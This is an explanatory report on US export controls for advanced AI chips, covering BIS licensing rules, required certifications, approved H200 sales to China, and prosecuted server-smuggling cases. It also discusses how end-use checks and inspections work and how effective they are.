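BIS has lengthened the list as controls on chips have grown. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* counts eight additions in a single rule, most of which concern factories that make chips. In May 2025 BIS also advised sellers to consider whether a data centre has the power and cooling for what it is ordering, which is one of the better tests. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a buyer of a hundred servers needs about a megawatt and should be able to produce an electricity contract of that size.

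Other red flags work badly in this market. Many honest buyers of AI servers are new cloud companies, and one founded eighteen months ago has little business history. A seller who halted a sale at every such flag would lose real customers, so sales staff learn to explain the flags away.

The November 2026 rule is stricter about data centres. The customer checks that the seller obtains must cover whether Chinese or other restricted owners control any of the tenants. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, that is a red flag. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that such a flag, if unresolved, presumptively establishes the seller's knowledge of the restricted use. A seller can therefore no longer treat a lack of customer information as evidence that it needs no licence, though an operator can still supply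 a complete but false answer.

### Nine certifications for an H200

The January 2026 rule contains BIS's longest list of required statements about any AI chip. To get case-by-case review, an exporter must make nine certifications or commit to submitting them before export. The table groups the certifications by where the exporter gets the information for each.

| What the exporter certifies | Where the answer comes from |
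|---|---|
| **Facts the exporter or a laboratory can observe** | |
| How many units it has shipped for use in the United States, the chip's performance figures, and the reason for any change to them | Sales records and product tests |
| Exports will not delay any US order for its advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity from US users | Its order book, plus an estimate of foundry capacity |
| Computing power sold to China and Macau is at most 50 percent of that sold for US use, for the same chip | Shipment records |
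| An independent US laboratory will review every shipment before export | The laboratory's certificate |
| **Facts it can partly check** | |
| No military, military-intelligence or weapons use or user, no blacklisted party to the sale, and no remote access for any of these | Screening lists for the names it has, the buyer for the rest |
| The physical security of the site | The buyer's description, or a visit |
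| **Facts it must repeat from the buyer** | |
| The buyer's customer checks for preventing forbidden remote access | The buyer |
| A list of intended remote users in China, Russia and six other countries, or with parents there | The buyer |
| If the buyer rents out computing power, a promise that it and its tenants will obey the military ban and limit who receives models trained on the chips | The buyer |

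Because every H200 has the same TPP, the 50 percent cap can be calculated from the number of chips shipped. If Nvidia had shipped 1.6 million H200s for American use since launch, up to 800,000 could go to China and Macau. A server maker applying in its own name would need Nvidia's totals, which depend partly on what American customers said about where they would install the chips.

The certification about foundry capacity is hard to support because it covers capacity that would "otherwise be used" for American users, including customers of Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia knows how many wafers it has booked at TSMC, but it would also have to know what TSMC would have done with those wafers without the Chinese orders.

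Laboratory testing is the strongest item on the list. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the sale, and it chooses its own sample from each batch. If a seller misdescribed the whole batch, as Toshiba Machine misdescribed its milling machines, testing one chip would reveal it. The laboratory could miss a small number of more powerful chips hidden among ordinary ones. If 10 chips out of 1,000 were wrong and the laboratory tested 50, it would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one.

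The certifications about remote users are hard to fulfil even for an honest buyer. Read literally, they would require a Chinese cloud company to list every intended customer in China, which is nearly its entire customer base. The company would also have to promise not to pass on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to anyone not disclosed in the licence application. Alibaba regularly publishes the weights of its Qwen models for anyone to download. If it trained a model on licensed H200s and published the weights, it would seem to break that promise.

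BIS writes that it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of these statements by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It can fairly easily confirm the statements about observable facts, which mainly protect American supply and keep out more powerful chips. Officials in Washington will struggle to confirm the statements about diversion and military use.

### A tariff that depends on the destination

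The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, and the laboratory has to test the chips there. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States on its way to China. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) points out that it would presumably incur a 25 percent import tariff there. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs in parallel on chips at the same performance thresholds.

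The tariff exempts chips for data centres in the United States and for several other domestic uses. The importer has to tell customs where the chips are headed. At a hypothetical price of $28,000 each, the importer would owe $7 million in tariffs on a thousand chips bound for Shenzhen and nothing on a thousand bound for a data centre in Texas.

If an importer claims the exemption and later exports the chips under a licence, officials can catch the false claim by comparing the import record with the export filing. A smuggler who claims the exemption files no export record, so officials cannot make this comparison, and the smuggler also avoids the tariff.

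President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would receive 25 percent of H200 sales to China. The January rule does not require this payment, although Business Today reports that it does. The government collects the money through a tariff, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

### Licences for Southeast Asia and Brazil

The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also applies to chip transfers within each of those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable, and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. BIS reviews applications case by case, looking at how well the destination enforces its own export controls and cooperates with the agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

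A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the seller must still file the monthly reports. In the hypothetical sale, the Singapore company needs a licence for its hundred servers. If Microsoft bought the same servers for the building next door, the seller would only have to report the sale. BIS presumably trusts American companies more because its investigators and the US courts can reach them.

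A front company could register in Delaware as easily as a disguised chip designer could in Dublin, so a seller that relies on the exemption should want to see who makes the buyer's decisions and who financed it.

Malaysia's government has less information than its permit rules suggest. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, in The Business Times, reports that after the rule came out, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament "we do not even know who is importing these chips" and said he had asked the United States for a list. The US government will soon have much of that list, since licence applications and monthly reports both go to BIS. Sending Malaysia a copy would take little effort, and drug regulators have long written to one another directly in the same way.

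### 879,868 chips on paper

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of applications to sell AI chips to China, which the government normally keeps confidential. Its chairman, Brian Mast, used a power to publish licence information when withholding it would be against the national interest. Companies had sought permission to sell 3.4 million chips. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications, all Nvidia H200s or AMD MI325Xs.

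Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, 75,000 each from Nvidia and AMD. ByteDance and a subsidiary received approval for about the same number, and the ride-hailing company Didi for 99,780, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). Alibaba received approval for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. Alibaba had asked for roughly 950,000, Business Today reports, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got all they requested. The number 75,000 recurs so often that BIS was probably capping what each chipmaker could sell to each buyer. If so, a buyer who wanted more had a reason to apply under a second name.

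Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. The Pentagon listed Tencent in January 2025 and added the other three in June 2026, after BIS had approved their chips. Being on the Pentagon's list, which is separate from the Entity List, does not by itself make a company a "military end user" under the export rules. An exporter could therefore certify that Tencent was not a military end user without formally contradicting the Pentagon.

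RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) quotes a committee statement that every application from Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as "low". Some of Nvidia's applications named two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which Mast calls "fake companies" and fronts for smuggling. Freedom Bunker reports that New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses in November, and also found ownership ties to firms under US sanctions. The empty offices don't prove that the companies were fake when Nvidia applied, and import agents can work from very small premises. But somebody could have visited the addresses before Nvidia named the companies. Mast spoke of what it would mean if BIS had approved sales through them, so the records don't seem to show whether it did.

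Commerce replied that its H200 licensing rests on the January rule, which it said adds significant national security requirements. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. Neither reply, as reported, explains the basis for the "low" assessment.

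Far fewer chips have gone to China than BIS approved. The records mark the orders as not shipped. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Business Today reports that Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, before halting shipments, including licensed ones. If each H200 sold for $25,000 to $30,000, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of the approved total. That total includes AMD's chips, so Nvidia will have shipped a somewhat larger share of its own.

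### What a signature is worth

Suppose a seller thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new buyer plans to divert its servers. It asks the buyer to sign an end-use statement. Honest buyers nearly always sign, and so do diverters, who have come to get the servers and have already decided to lie. Say that 99 percent of honest buyers sign and 95 percent of diverters do. Out of 1,000 such buyers, 900 are honest, of whom 891 sign, and 100 are diverters, of whom 95 sign. The chance that a buyer who has signed is a diverter is:

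95 / (95 + 891) = 9.6 percent

The signature has lowered the seller's estimate of the chance that the buyer is a diverter from 10 percent to 9.6 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the seller learns almost nothing from a signature as long as diverters sign almost as readily as honest buyers. BIS likewise could not use the "low" on the applications to tell one buyer from another, because Nvidia and AMD wrote it about every buyer.

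A refusal is much more informative than a signature. Of the 14 buyers in the example who won't sign, five are diverters, so a refusal should raise the seller's estimate of the chance that a buyer is a diverter to 36 percent. That is a good reason to ask for the statement anyway, and it supports the November rule's treatment of a data centre that won't describe its customer checks. But few diverters will be careless enough to refuse.

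The seller learns more from cooperative buyers if it asks for something that diverters find hard to supply. Suppose that, among 900 honest buyers and 100 diverters, 90 percent of the honest buyers can show an electricity contract large enough for the servers, but only 30 percent of the diverters can, because the others have no working data centre. Then 810 honest buyers and 30 diverters pass, and the chance that a buyer who passes is a diverter falls from 10 percent to 3.6 percent. Diverters could forge the contract, so the seller should confirm it with the power company by phone.

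Defenders of end-use statements reply that their purpose is to make the signer liable for the contents. A person who wilfully breaks US export law can go to prison for up to 20 years, and making a false statement to BIS, even through an exporter, is itself an offence. Prosecutors must prove that the accused acted wilfully, which is hard if he can say that nobody told him about the rules. A signed promise not to re-export the servers to China makes that defence much less believable. It also helps BIS justify putting a foreign company on the Entity List.

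The threat of prison can make a signed certificate better evidence that a buyer is honest, because it may deter some diverters from ordering. If it deters 40 of the 100 diverters, 57 of the remaining 60 sign, and the chance that a signer is a diverter falls to 6 percent. The improvement comes entirely from the diverters who don't order, and their number depends on what they have to lose. A distributor with a warehouse, a bank loan and a family in California may well be deterred, but the nominee director of a three-month-old company abroad probably won't be.

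Liability can also deter careful firms. ArentFox Schiff expected licences for exporters "with the courage and wherewithal to apply", which suggests that the certifications worry such firms. A seller that holds a signed statement can blame someone else, so it may ask fewer questions about the buyer. The knowledge standard is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if the seller has seen a warning sign or has obviously avoided one.

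A false certificate helps prosecutors only after someone discovers that it is false. A buyer in Singapore could sign a certificate in March, ship the servers to Shenzhen in June and keep paying the power bill in Johor, and nothing in the seller's files would change.

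## How false statements about AI servers got past sellers

Buyers of high-end Nvidia servers must certify how and where they will use the machines and must accept in-person inspections, according to the news site GZERO Media. Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips run these checks themselves, separately from the forms that BIS requires. Before the November 2026 rule, these checks were usually the main safeguard on a sale to Singapore or Malaysia.

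Prosecutors in Keelung, a port in northern Taiwan, described the checks on buyers when they brought a smuggling case in August 2026. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), customers buying servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had to be on Nvidia's whitelist, supply documents on the end user and end use, and agree not to resell the servers. Nvidia and the server maker, Super Micro, both checked the documents. For orders of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from both companies also had to visit the site.

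GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave these visits to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell. A salesperson who has just won an order for 130 servers has little reason to look for signs that the customer has nowhere to put them.

### Seventy-four servers from Taiwan

Keelung prosecutors say that Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server dealer, got onto the whitelist, but they have not disclosed how. They say it ordered 130 B300 servers and declared that it was the end user and would install them in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. The site was a data centre run by Chief Telecom, which rents out space for other companies' servers.

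Prosecutors say the defendants knew that Chief Telecom lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers. According to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026), an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang and a Super Micro employee nevertheless took "unsuspecting" colleagues to see the data centre and hid the fact that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space. Chang reported the inspection as complete, and Super Micro approved the sale. The colleagues presumably saw a real data centre with racks in it, and would have had to read the lease to discover the lie.

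Seventy-four of the 130 servers reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Taiwanese customs stopped the other 56, which the smugglers had declared as bound for Japan, according to Stan's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (2026). Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrest of two of its former employees.

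These are still allegations. Prosecutors want the maximum of five years in prison for four of the nine defendants, including Chang, and the head of Flying Tiger is on the run. Nobody has accused Nvidia of wrongdoing. Eight of the nine are charged with forgery and breach of trust over the lies told to the sellers. The end-user papers did not keep the servers in Taiwan, but they gave prosecutors a basis for these charges.

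### The servers sold to OBON

The Super Micro case in the United States is much larger. Its defendants are Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office (not the Nvidia manager); and Willy Sun, an outside broker. This account comes from the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the indictment.

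Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers in the company's name. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, identifies the company as Bangkok-based OBON. OBON's chief executive denies any involvement, according to Head Topics' *Thai-based OBON Corp. Suspected of Smuggling Super Micro Servers to China*. The servers typically went from the United States to Super Micro's buildings in Taiwan, then to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

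Super Micro's compliance team had to approve each allocation of servers, and it relied on documents that named the Southeast Asian company as the end user. In August 2025 Super Micro also audited the warehouse where the buyer said it was keeping its purchases. The defendants had filled it with non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines. They allegedly staged thousands of these replicas at the buyer's storage sites over the course of the scheme.

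When the Commerce Department later came to inspect, Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies. A surveillance camera recorded them loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them between boxes and machines. An inspector who compared the serial numbers with Super Micro's invoices could have found a perfect match.

The footage is the most striking evidence prosecutors have described, though their announcement did not explain what first made them suspicious. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun has pleaded guilty and that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew.

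Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro and describe its compliance team as a victim of the deception. The company says the defendants broke its policies. But this customer provided 5% of Super Micro's revenue from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), and a co-founder was vouching for the account. A compliance officer would have needed unusual courage, or a boss who did not answer to the sales side, to stop those sales.

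### Relabelled chips in Texas and New Jersey

In the Texas case, smugglers lied to sellers about the customers and to customs about the goods, according to a sworn complaint by a special agent of BIS (Fox 2025, *Criminal Complaint*). Straw buyers told sellers that the Nvidia chips were for customers in the United States, or in places where exports needed no licence, such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at several American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", apparently a made-up company. The export filings described the goods as "adapters" or "contactor controllers".

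A seller that believed it was making a domestic sale had little reason to ask for an end-use statement. It could have learned more from the source of the buyer's money. A Houston company that bought at least $60 million worth of chips from one American technology firm received at least $1.5 million directly from a logistics company in Hong Kong, and more through front companies. The technology firm saw the Houston company's payments but could not see who was paying the Houston company.

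The scheme came to light on 10 May 2025, when agents received a tip that pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse were on their way to China. Two days later agents, one of them undercover, went to the warehouse and found people changing the labels. After BIS took the goods away, the smugglers concluded that the undercover agent had stolen them and offered him $1 million for their return. They refused to pay until their own people had examined the chips, and sent six "inspectors" to do it.

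Fox's statement supports a charge against Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia company that employed at least four of the inspectors. It shows probable cause, which is well short of proof. Alan Hsu, the owner of the Houston company, admitted his part in the scheme when he pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025.

### The Lui arrest

Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a Californian technology company called Earthmade Computer, on 1 October 2026 on allegations of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors say that he and others gave American manufacturers false documents naming permitted destinations and end users, sent the servers to Malaysia and Singapore, and shipped them on to China.

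Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges* describes a January 2024 order for 27 servers, at about $7.614 million, that went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An email later sent to a Malaysian government official allegedly confirmed that a buyer in China had received all 27. If that is right, an American manufacturer had a document naming a permitted end user while an official in Malaysia had an email that contradicted it. Comparing the two would have exposed the lie, but no system existed to do so.

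Earthmade also received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024. Shipping companies don't normally pay for the cargo they carry. Earthmade's bank could see those payments but the manufacturers could not, so banks might be better placed than sellers to notice this kind of fraud. The allegations against Lui are untested, and the law presumes him innocent.

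### Megaspeed and Singapore's inquiry

Prosecutors have charged no one over Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Singapore is investigating alleged "false declarations" about the company's purchases, and whether servers sent to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere. Prime Minister Wong has said Singapore does not enforce American export controls, so it can pursue a lie told in Singapore much more easily than a shipment that broke only American rules. In 2025 officials from both countries inspected Megaspeed's premises and questioned a former executive, The Korea Times reports, but Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her.

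Megaspeed's licence-free purchases, which Reuters treats as lawful, were lawful only if the company had no Chinese ultimate parent. Megaspeed belonged to 7Road, a Chinese gaming firm, until 2023, when Swiftdata, a Singaporean company, bought it. Swiftdata's owners remain unclear, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The name of the parent was therefore the most important statement on Megaspeed's paperwork, and a seller who checked only the Singapore address would have missed the possible Chinese ownership.

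Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2025, after the Commerce Department raised questions about one of Megaspeed's executives. The United States blacklisted the company 17 months later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has maintained that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips.

According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, Bloomberg has since found Nvidia servers from the recent Blackwell generation in a Shanghai data centre, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped them to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte's record of the delivery was evidently accurate, but it covered the journey only as far as Malaysia.

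### What the dollar figures count

Press reports of these cases give sums that seem to contradict one another, mostly because the sums measure different things.

| Case | Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion | Everything the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025 |
| | $510 million | Servers allegedly diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 |
| Texas | $160 million | Chip shipments bound for Hong Kong and China |
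| | $60 million | One Houston company's purchases from one supplier, at least |
| Lui | $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled, at least |
| | $176 million | Money from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024 |
| Taiwan | $40 million | Rough value of the 74 servers |
| | $21.2 million | Illicit proceeds of the fugitive head of Flying Tiger |
| Megaspeed | $4.6 billion | Nvidia hardware linked to the company, 2023 to 2025 |

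Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that "massive quantities" of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, but they tie only $510 million worth to particular weeks. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", which seems inconsistent with the thousands of dummy servers.

Taiwanese prosecutors have not given an official value for the 74 servers. GZERO Media's figure of $40 million comes to about $540,000 each. The Next Web reports that a B300 server sells in China for around $1 million, nearly double the American price, so the buyers may have paid about $74 million in total. The markup would then be about $34 million, and $21.2 million is a believable share of that for the man who allegedly organised the purchase.

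The Megaspeed sum needs the most caution. C4ADS, an American non-profit funded mostly by the US government, linked $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware to the company, and Tom's Hardware says all of it went to China. But Megaspeed also ran data centres in Southeast Asia, and no court has found that any of its servers were diverted.

The American and Taiwanese cases cover about $1 billion of hardware ($510 + $160 + $300 + $40 million), excluding Megaspeed and the untied part of the Super Micro purchases. At the prices in these cases, and about $30,000 for a chip sold on its own, that would be 22,000 to 29,000 chips.

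### Estimates of the total

Estimates of all the chips smuggled to China are much higher and vary widely. In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They based this on press reports and other public evidence of smuggling. Their range is wide because so little of the trade can be observed.

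C4ADS instead searched Chinese procurement records and trade data for entries that named a restricted chip. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. An earlier search covering several years had found $6.48 million worth. Another $13.4 million worth passed through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. These results are a minimum, because the method misses every shipment whose papers describe the chips as something else, as the Texas smugglers' papers did. The three sums add up to less than $22 million, against $4.6 billion for Megaspeed, so the C4ADS total depends almost entirely on a judgement about that one company.

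Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. The smuggled stock and the total stock are both uncertain, so a mistake about Huawei's output would change this share even if the smuggling estimate were correct.

Bloomberg instead looked at where the chips might go and found operators in western China building dozens of data centres that could house 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. Its sources say US officials now believe China has already smuggled at least that many. The building plans may overstate how many chips arrived, since they show what operators hoped to get. But if the true number is close to 115,000 or 140,000, the chips in the charged cases are about a fifth of it.

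### The power that OBON would have needed

Checking the buyer's power supply, as BIS advised in May 2025, would have raised a serious question about OBON. Officials told Bloomberg that OBON would have needed 100 megawatts of data-centre space to run what it bought, but did not have it. Publicly available figures lead to a similar conclusion.

The calculation divides the $2.5 billion by the price of a server, then multiplies the number of servers by the power each one draws. OBON's exact mix of models isn't public, so the table covers two cases, one in which every server held H100s and one in which every server held the newer B300s. The H100 server price comes from Lui's order for 27 servers, and the B300 server price comes from the Taiwanese case. The power ratings are Nvidia's published maximums for its own eight-chip servers, and Super Micro's should draw roughly the same.

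| | All H100 | All B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per server | $282,000 | $540,000 |
| Servers for $2.5 billion | 8,865 | 4,630 |
| Maximum draw per server | 10.2 kW | about 14 kW |
| Draw of all servers | 90 MW | 65 MW |
| With 30 percent added for cooling and losses | 118 MW | 84 MW |

The officials' figure of 100 megawatts falls between the two results. Engadget reports that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. If that means 300 megawatts, OBON's purchases would have taken up about a third of the country's capacity. A project of that size would have had a site, a grid connection and a good deal of local press coverage.

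Nvidia rejects this reasoning. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the United States should welcome a young company's plans to grow in a friendly country instead of treating them as suspicious, and that start-ups use servers as financial assets to secure funding and data-centre space. This argument has some merit, since Nvidia's best chips are often scarce and a new cloud company may well order servers before its building is ready. OBON had also announced in May 2024 that it would deploy Super Micro servers for Siam AI Cloud, another Thai company, so a salesperson might reasonably have assumed that the servers would go into another company's data centre.

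But if the servers were for Siam AI Cloud, the papers naming the buyer as the end user were wrong or at least incomplete, and a careful seller would have asked about that. A growth plan also explains ordering servers much better than it explains taking delivery of them and leaving them unused. If servers last five years, $510 million worth loses about $8.5 million in value a month, even in boxes, and Super Micro's auditors were looking at machines in a warehouse three months after the deliveries of May 2025. A start-up with investors would usually want the servers running.

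A shortage of power doesn't prove diversion, and a seller that refused every buyer without a finished building would lose honest customers. The seller could instead ask for the address, the power contract and the date the electricity will come on, then deliver servers in stages as power becomes available. An honest start-up should be able to accept this, since it can't use the servers any sooner.

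In Taiwan, the seller could also have checked whether the data centre had enough power for the servers. At 14 kilowatts each, 130 B300 servers draw about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. Prosecutors say the defendants knew that Chief Telecom could not supply that much and kept quiet. Calling the data centre might not have helped, because one of the accused was a project manager there.

### What Nvidia changed

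Nvidia has since cut its list of approved customers in Asia by more than half. Its employees visited customers' data centres, examined their contracts and interviewed end users to weed out shell companies, according to Telepolis' Polish report *NVIDIA mówi dość. Gigant zaczyna walkę z przemytem*. Chinese firms are reportedly finding it harder to get powerful chips. This suggests the checks are having some effect, though the arrests and the new rules may be part of the reason.

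Analysts quoted in Business Today's *New rules of AI chip access* expect ownership declarations, contract checks and possible site visits to slow purchases, which matters more to a start-up with a tight budget than to a large firm with its own lawyers. In response to the November 2026 rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop all server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, GZERO Media reports.

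On 30 November Nvidia also announced a chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board, and promised more checks at customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. The new reporting line may matter more than the extra visits, because prosecutors in the Taiwanese case say the manager who authorised the release of the B300s had also reported the staged inspection as complete.

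## Inspecting chips after delivery

Nvidia's promise to visit more customers after delivery copies the end-use checks that governments have done for decades. In these checks, an official visits a foreign buyer to confirm that it is genuine and, if the goods have arrived, that it still has them and uses them as agreed.

### From a shipping record to a rating

Suppose the operator of a data centre in Johor has declared 1,000 AI servers, and BIS wants to know whether they are still there.

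Analysts in the United States choose which sites to check by searching shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky sales, then propose the checks to a supervisor. They did this rather haphazardly in 2022 and 2023, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks aimed at diversion to Russia and Belarus. The eight analysts who chose these checks searched millions of records by hand. One looked at shipments 12 months old and another at shipments up to five years old. Most did not know about or did not use the bureau's guidelines on which shipments to target.

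BIS then has to arrange the visit. American officers have no powers in Malaysia, so they need the company to let them in and the host government to allow the visit. In China the Ministry of Commerce arranges visits, and long delays there led BIS to set deadlines in October 2022. If a government has not allowed a check within 60 days, BIS begins adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes it harder for American firms to sell to it. After another 60 days, BIS can add the company to the Entity List. Kurland (2024), then a senior enforcement official at BIS, told senators that the bureau had added 31 parties in China to the Unverified List in 2023 because nobody had scheduled their checks in time. The policy seems unfair because it punishes a company for its government's delay, but it gives the company a reason to press its officials.

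Asking for consent also warns a dishonest buyer. The brokers in the Super Micro case had time to set out dummy servers before the inspector came.

At the site, the officer counts the servers and compares the total with the invoice. This would show if 100 servers were missing, but not if the operator had replaced them with 100 older ones from another building. To detect that, the officer has to compare the serial numbers with those the manufacturer shipped. A smuggler can move a serial number sticker to another server, so it is better to switch the server on and read the number stored in its electronics. This also exposes dummy servers, because they won't start.

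The officer then recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer has the goods and is using them as the rules require. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of diversion or another breach. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused or nobody could find it.

A supervisor in the United States decides the final rating, often without seeing the evidence. Of 157 files the auditors examined, 111 lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. For seven of these, analysts could not find any supporting documents, not even the officer's trip report. An unfavorable rating should start an investigation, and an unfavorable or unverified rating should put the company on an internal watch list that flags its future licence applications. The auditors found that 7 of 38 unfavorable checks led to no investigation. BIS took up to 706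 days to add companies with unverified checks to the watch list, and it never added 15 of them.

### How many checks, and what they find

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 came before shipment. The total was up from about 1,440 checks in 60 countries in 2024, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025).

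BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Officers posted abroad carried out about 88 percent of the 1,840 checks, so if there were 12 of them all year, each averaged about 135 visits. That is almost three per working week, which, on top of travel and paperwork, would have left little time to inspect a large data centre.

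By July 2026 the number of BIS officers posted abroad had risen to 25, and BIS had asked Congress for enough money to post 65 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Kessler also told Congress that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. Where BIS has no officer nearby, it can send agents from the United States or ask embassy staff to do the check, though their main job is to help American firms sell abroad. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has warned of "potentially conflicting duties" when such staff check firearms exports.

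Chinese buyers get very few visits. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong over five years, about one for every 14,600 exports. The bureau objected to the audit's similar comparison for Russia because most American exports, such as farm products, need no such check. The objection is fair. The share of AI servers that officers inspect would be much more useful, but the bureau's annual report doesn't give it.

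The unfinished checks are harder to excuse. Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in the bureau's database months or years later, including 23 that officers had never carried out. BIS managers learned this from the auditors. The 23 checks covered goods worth $1.75 million, or about $76,000 per check. An eight-chip H100 server costs more than three times that, so these were probably not large AI sales.

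The annual report also doesn't give the results of the 1,840 checks. The latest detailed results cover the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus. The State Department publishes results for Blue Lantern, its own programme for checking buyers of American weapons, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements* summarises them.

| | BIS checks related to Russia and Belarus | Blue Lantern |
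|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2021 to September 2023 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Checks completed | 676 | More than 350 |
| Favorable | 80 percent | 73 percent |
| Unfavorable | 6 percent | 27 percent |
| Unverified | 14 percent | Not a separate rating |

Blue Lantern's 27 percent is more fairly compared with BIS's 20 percent than with its 6 percent, because the State Department counts a refusal to cooperate as unfavorable, whereas BIS would usually rate it unverified. Refusals were the most common reason for an unfavorable result in Blue Lantern, with 55 cases. Officials also cited damaging information about the foreign company 29 times, failure to confirm an order or delivery 20 times, doubts about whether the company existed nine times and insecure storage five times.

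Neither rate measures how common diversion is, because officials choose suspicious buyers to check. The rates also vary widely from year to year. A year earlier, Blue Lantern's overall rate was more than a third. Its rate for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7 to 50 percent, but officials began only about 16 checks there in 2025.

A bad rating is useful only if BIS acts on it. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee and a political opponent of the administration, complained in July that BIS had not updated the Entity List for more than nine months, and cited a report that it had held off listing over 100 companies flagged as security risks. BIS responds to such criticism by pointing to its penalties, which rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the largest penalties fell on American firms such as Cadence, and the Entity List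 is a greater threat to a data-centre operator in Asia than an American fine.

A 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress each year on end-use checks involving companies on the Entity List and the Military End User List, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). These reports may provide better figures on the results of the checks, at least for those companies.

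### How many servers to look at

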